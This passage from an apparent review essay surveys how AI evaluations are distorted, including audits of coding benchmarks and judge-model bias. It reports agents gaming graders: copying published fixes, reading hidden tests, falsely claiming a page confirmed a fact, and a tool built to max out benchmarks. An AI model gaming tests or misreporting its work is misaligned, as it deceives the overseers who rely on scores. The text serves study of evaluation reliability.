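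In one violation, an agent that had to write a test for a web application downloaded the test that the application's developers had published and submitted a copy. In another run, an agent said that a web page had confirmed a fact, although the page had returned only its introduction. Luo and colleagues called that pass unearned but not a violation, because nothing showed that the false statement had exploited a weakness in the grader.

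The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro. The table counts tasks, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it was one:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes | Violation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 | 73% (60–84%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 11% (4–25%) |
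| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0% (0–4%) |

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the other models had one. This gave Opus more chances to commit a violation, so the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than measured. Among the OpenAI models, the increase was larger for passes labeled violations (from 2% to 68%) than for all unearned passes (from 30% to 70%).

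On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate was above 13%. Many SWE-Bench Pro tasks left the published fix where the agent could access it, and most of the later fall in violations came from agents no longer using it. Across all five benchmarks, violations that involved using a published fix fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

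Luo and colleagues worked from existing runs and did not make sure that every model had the same access to the internet and to the project's history. Some of the fall may have come from closing off that access, so they don't conclude that the newer models are better behaved.

### Tasks that drop out of the comparison

The falling rates are also hard to interpret because the audit covers only passes. When a model stops exploiting a task, it may fail the task instead, and the task then leaves the denominator. The remaining tasks may be ones on which exploits were already less common, so the violation rate can fall even if the model's behaviour on them hasn't changed.

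Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks on which Luo and colleagues had compared the two earlier Claude models. Fable 5 had used a violation to pass 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated Fable 5's violation rate on the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. Dropping the 13 tasks accounts for only about 7 points of the 62-point fall in the violation rate. The effect must be smaller for the OpenAI models, since 71 violations disappeared and only 8 tasks dropped out.

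Dividing the number of tasks with violations by the number attempted gives each model the same denominator. Luo and colleagues gave the Claude models 70 tasks. Fable 5 had violations on 39 (56%) and Fable 5.1 on 4 (6%). These counts exclude failed runs, so Fable 5.1 may have attempted exploits that didn't work.

The same counts show that a success rate can be misleading. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so a leaderboard based on total passes would rank Fable 5 well ahead. Excluding unearned passes, Fable 5 passed 13 and Fable 5.1 passed 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of the other tasks honestly if it hadn't found the answers, so 13 is a lower limit on how many it could solve.

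### Why 87% agreement gave a kappa of 0.25

To check the audit, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passes. They agreed on whether each pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases (87%). Yet their *kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In all five disagreements, the same person was the harsher one. Together with the kappa, this implies the following counts:

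| | Second labeller: unearned | Second labeller: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| First labeller: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

The first labeller called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the second called 33 unearned. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed in (38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) of cases, or about 83%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

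(0.8718 − 0.8284) / (1 − 0.8284) = 0.25

The labellers rarely disagreed, but they agreed on only one legitimate pass, so the sample hardly tested whether they could recognise one. When they also separated violations from other unearned passes, agreement fell to 79%, but kappa rose to 0.54 because the labels were more evenly spread.

The audit's verdict matched theirs in all 31 cases where they agreed on one of the three labels. But at most one of those passes was legitimate, so the check gives almost no evidence of how often the audit mistakes a legitimate pass for a violation. To measure that, the researchers would need to label many more passes that the audit had called legitimate, along with legitimate passes that look suspicious. There is more reason to trust the high rates on SWE-Bench Pro than this check alone provides, because copying a published fix often leaves clear traces. In one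 example, the trajectory shows the agent opening the fix and then submitting nearly the same code, line for line.

Jain, at the software company Cursor, found a similar problem in a separate audit, described in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor closed off the project's history and restricted internet access. Such a drop doesn't equal the share of copied fixes, because an agent that can no longer copy may still solve some of the tasks.

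### Different audits catch different passes

Some evaluators don't require evidence of intent from the agent's stated reasoning. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. The agent's explanations can support a finding but are never required, because a rule that relied on them would find fewer exploits in models that reveal less of their reasoning. *OWE-Bench* also counts attempts that were blocked or later undone, which an audit of passes would usually leave out. People check every finding.

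Whether looking something up is an exploit depends on the rules. A programmer at work is normally expected to use a published fix, and *OWE-Bench* allows agents to reuse public methods and code. CAISI recommends stating clearly in the task what the agent may do, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for requirements that the submitted code doesn't meet, regardless of how the agent produced it. A language model compares each passing submission with the task's instructions and writes new tests for anything that seems missing. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. Another model then rejects tests for anything the instructions didn't ask for.

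This method refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passes on five coding benchmarks, or 34%. The rate was 8% on SWE-bench Verified, 29% on SWE-bench Pro and 44% on DeepSWE, whose makers had written new tests to avoid such weaknesses. In many of the refuted passes, the agent overlooked a case that the original tests didn't check, so the 34% is not a rate of reward hacking.

The method also cannot detect a copied fix. An exact copy of the reference solution will pass every new test, because Yao and colleagues keep only tests that the reference solution passes. Their 29% on SWE-bench Pro came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with a 68% violation rate in Scale AI's audit. The two studies used different settings, but the figures need not match even on the same runs, because Scale AI's audit counts working code that the agent copied as a violation, while Yao and colleagues' audit counts it as a sound pass.

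Writing new tests for every submission is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried auditing a few submissions per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72% of the passes that the full audit had refuted, at 15% of the cost. But the full audit had refuted only about half of the passes that the cheaper version rejected. They attribute much of this disagreement to vague instructions, because a test based on one reading of a task can fail submissions based on another.

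### Inspecting a benchmark before use

An audit of trajectories can find a flaw in a benchmark only after some agent has exploited it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) argues that waiting for that is costly and unreliable. It presents BenchJack, an agent that checks a benchmark for known kinds of flaw and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks.

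Some benchmark makers now run such checks before release. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks in which an agent repairs a broken online service. Fu and colleagues ran each task with a known solution, which had to pass, to check that the grader accepts a proper repair. They also ran each task with an agent that did nothing, which had to fail, to check that the grader rejects a service that is still broken. This second run doesn't test whether an agent could exploit the grader, so they also had other agents try to game every task.

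Inspecting a benchmark can show how agents could exploit it, but not whether they have. Scores on a benchmark with a serious loophole may still be valid if no agent has used it, and a later model may find loopholes that the inspection missed. Evaluators therefore also need to audit agents' trajectories.

### Why a repaired test needs fresh attempts

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and found that replaying the recorded exploit to confirm that it no longer works can give false reassurance about the repair.

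In one SWE-Bench Pro task, evaluators blocked the route an agent had used to read protected material, and a replay of that attempt failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and in one of seven new attempts the agent read it. The evaluators removed the copy and ran another round with two models. Neither model reached the protected material in any attempt, and one attempt passed legitimately.

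Fresh attempts also show whether an agent can still solve the task. In another benchmark, agents had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot, and three models had found existing descriptions online. Each had used a different source, so the researchers cut off outside internet access rather than block a single address. When each model then got three new attempts, only Fable 5 passed, and only once. The task was still solvable, but much harder than it had seemed from the earlier scores.

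The repair also has to change the environment the agent works in. In the remaining task, the agent had copied the fix from the project's history. One of the task's settings also identified the fix, but the benchmark software ignored that setting, so deleting it would have had no effect. After the fix was removed from the history, new attempts produced legitimate passes.

Luo and colleagues audited the new passes by the same standard as the old ones and found all of them legitimate. They limit this finding to the models and number of attempts they tried, and a small sample can't support a broader claim. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy of the answer, four attempts will all miss it 54% of the time, and it would take 20 attempts to bring that below 5%.

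## Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model can also pass a test by reasoning badly and still getting the right answer, without exploiting anything. For example, a model asked for 15% of 80 might write that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and that the result is 12. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel out. A grader that checks only the answer records a pass, even though the same reasoning might give a wrong answer with other numbers.

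This example comes from Advani's *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026). Evaluators look for such cases by asking a model to write out its reasoning, then having experts or judge models check it for mistakes.

### How often it happens

Advani tested three small open models on school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require facts from several articles. The study covered 10,734 solutions, including those with wrong answers. Three judge models scored each step as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the reasoning counted as flawed if a solution's average score was below 0.8. By this measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of the correct answers from Mistral 7B, 55% of those from Llama 3 8B and 69% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

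The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a five-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.8 and counts as sound, even if the answer depends on the wrong step. The judge models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66 on 500 steps, but they may miss the same errors.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on Spain's multiple-choice exam for medical residency. The models gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A judge model compared these reasons with a physician's published commentary, but could accept a different reason if it was clinically sound. Qwen3 8B rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 38% of its correct answers. The share was 19% for Qwen3 14B, 15% for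 MedGemma 27B and 13% for Gemma 3 27B.

One question described a former smoker with newly swollen fingertips, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, but the physician had ruled it out because the swelling appeared too suddenly.

These percentages rest on only 60 to 79 correct answers per model, and no physician checked the judge's verdicts. The judge was wrong in at least one case, where the models had to assess a statement that a patient with kidney disease was unlikely to have heavy protein loss. Three models rejected the statement because such loss is likely. The judge marked them down, although the physician gave the same reason.

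Both studies used small open models that are much weaker than today's best. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Physicists checked most of the solutions for the first false step, two language models debated the errors in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements.

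Of 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but in 22 of these the answer did not depend on it. The model had corrected the error, made it while exploring an approach, made it in a side remark, or made a calculation error too small to matter. Only two answers (1.3%) depended on a bad argument. One of those questions asked whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which was right only because the added mass also lowers the frequency. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a model's reasoning depend on one another, also found that most errors are not used in deriving the final answer.

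Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The reviewers also knew the right answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for frontier models on scientific problems, from 8% to 44% of correct answers. It counts any solution that replaces the step the question was meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, looked for primes nearby and multiplied them until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure because it bypasses the intended number theory. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves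 the answer. The reasoning is therefore valid, though it may not show the skill the question was meant to test.

Experts labelled 300 solutions to test the judge models used in that study. The judges caught 61% of the shortcuts, so Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds. But the published figures imply that the judges also flagged about 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. The sample contained unusually many suspicious solutions, so false alarms may be rarer elsewhere. Even so, they could account for much of the lowest shortcut rates.

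### Whether judge models notice

Most of these rates depend on judge models, which may overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with a dataset called VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer. They used four kinds of change:

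- They shuffled the steps of the solution.
- They removed an essential step.
- They had a language model write a circular argument for the answer.
- They deleted a fact from the problem, so that the solution relied on information nobody had supplied.

Nine reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it gave full marks to a sound solution or anything less to a flawed one. The instructions included examples of a shuffled solution that deserved a 1 and a solution with an invented fact that deserved a 0. The models also solved the original problems and graded two comparison sets. In a separate study, 195 people did the same tasks on a smaller set of grade-school problems.

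| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the last task, at 83.4%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and the older o1 scored 25.2%. The models usually caught circular arguments, but they all did poorly when a step was missing. People were close to chance on those cases too.

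The 74.5% for people is not directly comparable with the models' scores, because the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also graded more strictly, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, so they may have penalized some flawed ones without finding the flaw. Comparing each grader's performance on different tasks is more informative. People were 6 points worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems. The difference was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5.

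Some of the models' errors look like leniency. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of the last 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks, as many teachers would, assuming that the student had done the subtraction mentally. This grade was wrong because the grading instructions treated leaps in logic as serious errors.

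### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute many of the failures to *answer confirmation bias*. A judge that knows or works out the right answer, and sees that the solution reaches it, accepts the steps too readily. In their written reasoning, the judges often solved the problem themselves, then overlooked the flaw or excused it.

The researchers tested whether a correct final answer causes models to accept flawed solutions. For each of four open-weight models, they took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of the altered solutions.

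The researchers also used *activation patching*. They recorded the network's internal values at the position of the wrong answer and copied them into a run in which the model was reading the right one. The text still showed the right answer, but the rest of the computation used the values for the wrong one. This reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts.

These experiments show that the answer affects the model's verdict, but not necessarily that a right answer makes the model miss flaws in the reasoning. A solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway, and in one published example the model rejected the altered solution only because it noticed the wrong answer.

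An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues provides better evidence on this point. Seven judge models checked 82 physics solutions that had false steps and wrong answers. Each judge saw every solution under three conditions: without an answer key, with the true answer, and with a note falsely presenting the solution's wrong answer as correct. Judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often with the false note than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no key.

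In 177 cases, a judge without a key had correctly identified the first false step. When the same judges received the false note, they passed 98 of those solutions (55%). With the true answer, they passed only two. The reasoning was identical each time and the judges could find the error, so being told that the answer was right must have led many of them to accept the solution. Even a strong judge, Claude Fable 5, flagged 83% of the solutions without a key but only 19% with the false note.

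The bias also works in the other direction. Judges given sound solutions with a false answer key flagged errors 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution, where the reviewers had found nothing wrong.

Giving a judge the true answer can therefore make it look better at checking reasoning than it is. In the main experiment, with eight judges, the true answer raised detection by 30 points for solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, detection changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign of improvement. A program that only compared answers would catch none of those 24. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the true answer and reporting results for right and wrong answers separately.

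*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar precaution for human reviewers, who would read the reasoning with the answer masked, then check whether the answer follows from it. However, a judge can still solve an easy problem itself when the answer is masked. Training a model specifically to check individual steps doesn't remove the weakness either. One such model tested by Sun and colleagues caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 68% of flawed solutions with right answers.

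A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is grading. On graph theory proofs in *GTBench* (2026), GPT-4o and human experts gave GPT-5 nearly the same score, 82% and 81%. GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 36%, while the experts gave it 21%.

When right answers with wrong reasoning are rare, even a judge that catches most of them may raise too many false alarms. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied students' explanations on a mathematics website. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8). Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of such cases, which made up only 1.6% of the responses. In 1,000 responses, it would find about 13 of the 16 cases and raise nearly 60 false alarms.

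### Agreeing that an answer is wrong, but not why

Evaluators who want to identify failure modes also need to know what went wrong, and reviewers often disagree about that. In the physics study, the physicists and the debating models agreed for 96% of solutions on whether the final answer was correct, and for 79% on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they named the same step only 51% of the time.

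Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined one failure mode, where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 classified their failures. Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the solutions. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.93), but barely more than expected by chance on whether the model had dropped a detail (kappa 0.09).

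The category might have been too vague, so Beesetty had a second group of native speakers review the 142 solutions that the first group had judged wrong. The two groups' kappa was 0.66 on the 121 solutions for which both gave a definite verdict, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the cases it could decide. The original prompt had defined the category more broadly and told Claude to look for evidence of every failure mode in every solution, which may have encouraged it to find some.

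Half of the failures also showed evidence of more than one failure mode. The software assigned each failure to the first category that matched, so the results depended on the order in which it checked the categories. Changing that order moved the share of failures attributed to dropped details from 26% to 76%.

Some of the disagreement came from a translation error. One problem asked what percentage of a group of puppies had spots. In English, one owner's dogs each had "13 puppies with spots", which made 801 of the 900 puppies spotted, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", so only 99 of the 900 were spotted, or 11%. None of the twelve models got the expected answer in either language. With its original prompt, Claude reported that the model had dropped a detail in 27 of 32 such solutions, although the detail was missing from the translation. The two groups of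 people reported this in 4 and 8.

Over the whole sample, Claude reported dropped details 1.81 times as often as the first group of people. Excluding every version of the puppy problem lowered the ratio to 1.17. Faulty tests can distort results even more. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts who audited 152 cases from three public physics benchmarks attributed 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the models.

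### When a flawed explanation matters

One objection to all these studies is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The model may calculate correctly but explain itself badly, or write a convincing derivation for an answer it reached some other way.

In *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, researchers inserted misleading content into mathematics problems. The content changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.3% of trials with GPT-4o and 1.2% with Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the content in 13% of trials, and Claude's mentioned it in 75%. An evaluator who judged the content's influence by reading the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the difference between the models.

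Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In the Spanish exam study, Gemma 3 27B answered 77% of the questions correctly when it gave only an option number, but 62% when it also had to give reasons. Its explanations may therefore reveal little about how it answers when nobody asks for them.

A flawed explanation is therefore only weak evidence of a flawed process. If users need only the answer, an evaluator can check the process more directly by changing the problem so that the faulty method gives a wrong result. For the student's subtraction rule, one such problem is (−5) − (−8). A model that keeps getting such variants right is probably not using the method it described.

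The explanation matters in itself when people rely on it. A medical student who read MedGemma's answer about the smoker would learn something false about pulmonary fibrosis, even though the diagnosis was right. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step to be valid, however the model found it. A doctor may use a model's reasons to decide whether to trust its advice, and the models in the exam study were no less confident when their reasons were wrong. Developers who read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct need it to reflect what the model is doing, which even a logically valid explanation can fail to do.

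## Why expert reviewers reject work that passed the tests

Code can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the airline's booking software by copying 40 lines from another file, and every test passes. If somebody later corrects a mistake in the original lines, the copy will still contain it, so an experienced programmer would tell the agent to reuse the existing code. The tests can't detect this problem because the software works correctly today.

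Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which contains the edits and a description of them. A *maintainer*, who is responsible for the project, merges the change into the software, asks for revisions or rejects it. Evaluators can find near-misses by comparing these decisions with the test results, and can look to the maintainers' reasons for indications of what the tests left out.

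### How a rejection becomes evidence

A reviewer may reject work because they distrust AI, or because they care about a detail that colleagues would ignore. To reduce these problems, evaluators recruit people who accept or reject the same kind of work in their jobs, and hide who wrote each piece. The reviewers pick a reason for each decision from a fixed list, so evaluators can count the reasons and compare them between models. They also explain the decision in their own words, which can reveal reasons missing from the list.

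Evaluators also mix in work already known to be good and measure how often the reviewers reject it. If reviewers reject 30% of this work, a 30% rejection rate for an agent's work may not mean that any of it is bad.

### METR's study of agents' code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this design in a study published in March 2026 to find out how many of the fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the software's maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

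The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents built on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a separate check on the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. Projects normally run automatic checks on new code, but these did not work on the old versions used here, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the review more lenient than usual.

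For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge, from 0 to 100%.

### Adjusting for reviewers who reject good work

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes written by humans, although all of these had passed the tests and the projects had already merged them. On average, the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections seem to have been about final details, on which maintainers can reasonably differ.

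METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that reviewers accept 68% of good changes and none of the bad ones. If a share *g* of a model's changes is good, reviewers will accept 0.68*g* of the total, and dividing by 0.68 gives *g*.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that the maintainers would reject. Its published counts imply that about 57% of the agents' changes passed the tests and the maintainers would have accepted about 22%. Dividing 22% by 0.68 gives roughly 33%, which is 24 points below the pass rate. METR reports an average gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without this division, the gap is 34.9 points.

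The agents' adjusted rates may be too high, because reviewers probably accept some bad changes too. If they accept 10% of the bad ones, a raw rate of 34% implies that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, of the changes were good, not 50%. But maintainers may also have recognised some human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted rates too low.

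The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would remain substantial across that range, from about 16 points with a baseline of 54% to about 30 with one of 80%.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest, so it is unclear whether its larger gap comes from stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

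METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the models that were the best on the benchmark at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

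The unadjusted difference looks more certain, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, but part of it would appear even if every passing change were good. If reviewers reject 32% of good work, the gap would be 10 points for a model that passes 32% of the problems and 21 points for one that passes 66%.

### How the reasons changed between models

The fixed list had three reasons:

- *Core functionality*: the change doesn't solve the problem, or contains bugs.
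- *Breaks other code*: the change damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: for example, the code is too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Some changes that passed the tests still failed on core functionality, so the tests had checked too little. Yao and colleagues found the same weakness when they wrote extra tests for this benchmark.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes faulty in core functionality. The share of changes that the maintainers accepted hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more changes passed the tests and were faulted only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

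METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection, so an increase in one reason doesn't mean that the problem has become more common. Suppose that 60% of a model's changes are badly written, whether or not they work. If half of the changes work, reviewers will reject 50% for not working and another 30% for code quality. If a new model writes equally bad code but 80% of its changes work, rejections for code quality will rise to 48%. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4. Reviewers can avoid this problem by recording every fault.

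### Good changes that fail the tests

The comparison would be unfair if the tests had rejected many changes that maintainers would have merged. To check this, the maintainers reviewed the 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of the 27 problems (3.7%).

The sample is small, and METR did not choose it at random. The 95% interval for the share of failing changes that the tests wrongly rejected extends to about 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would still be about 13 points.

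Epoch AI, another research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, while OpenAI's audit found tests that reject working code in at least 16% of them. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may require details that another correct solution would lack. This affects the score only when an agent submits a correct solution without those details, so the share of correct solutions rejected can be much smaller than the share of faulty problems.

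### How far the result applies

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The changes were also small, with the human ones averaging about 17 lines.

The effect on estimates of what agents can do is still large. METR often describes a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

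The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that a model can still do well on benchmarks without satisfying an employer, but it doesn't show how large the gap METR found would be for today's models.

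### The smaller study of 2025

METR had tried a simpler version of the comparison seven months earlier, in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the changes was ready to merge.

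Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four. The original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

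One task was to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function behaved exactly like the human-written one and passed all 26 tests. But it was longer, repeated unnecessary checks, and did its own counting although the project already had a function for that. METR estimated that repairing the whole change would take 15 minutes.

Finding no acceptable changes among four is weak evidence. By the zero-failure formula, the true acceptance rate for passing changes could be as high as 53%. The later study's rate, just under 40% before the adjustment, is well below that. The 2025 reviewers were also stricter, because they counted a change as unacceptable if it had any one of five kinds of fault. They were not maintainers of the projects, they knew that an agent had written the code, and they did not review human changes for comparison. The human versions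 of these changes averaged more than 500 lines, which left much more room for faults.

### Why maintainers reject agents' code on GitHub

Maintainers also accept or reject agents' real pull requests in public GitHub projects, where acceptance rates look much higher than in METR's study. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by five agents, including 84% of those for documentation and 64% of those for bug fixes.

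The two kinds of rate measure different things. On GitHub, a person often chooses the task and may discard poor attempts before anyone else sees them. Reviewers can also ask for revisions or fix the code themselves. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests. In 15% of them, reviewers had made comments that led to revisions or had made edits themselves. For GitHub Copilot's agent, the share was 59%. Most of this help concerned missing tests, automatic checks and the project's conventions, much like the faults in METR's studies.

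Rejections on GitHub are harder to interpret, because maintainers often close a pull request without explaining why. Researchers have read samples of rejected pull requests and sorted them by reason:

| | Rejected pull requests by agents | No human review, or no visible reason | Faulty code or failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% | 24% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | 2% |
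| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | 36% |

The second row comes from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which relied on what people wrote in the discussion. The other two teams also counted a failed automatic check as a reason, which probably explains much of the difference in the last column. Peralta and colleagues also removed pull requests on which only bots had commented, which lowers their share with no visible reason.

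An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), also relied on review comments and attributed only four of 92 rejections (4.4%) to technical faults. Low figures like this don't show that the agents' code was sound, because a maintainer who sees a failed check may close the pull request without giving a reason the researchers could record.

Many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the code. Ehsani and colleagues found that 142 of the 562 pull requests they examined (25%) duplicated work in another pull request. Others proposed features that the maintainers did not want, or were only meant to test an agent and not to be merged. A rejection rate from GitHub therefore can't be used as a failure rate.

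Nakashima and colleagues also read 109 rejected pull requests by people. Of these, 62% were rejected without a stated reason, almost as large a share as for agents. Seven reasons appeared only for agents, but the researchers had read five times as many rejections of agents' work. The most common stated problem among the seven, a change being too large to review, appeared in eight cases. If it were equally common among people's rejected pull requests, there would still be about a 23% chance of finding none in the human sample.

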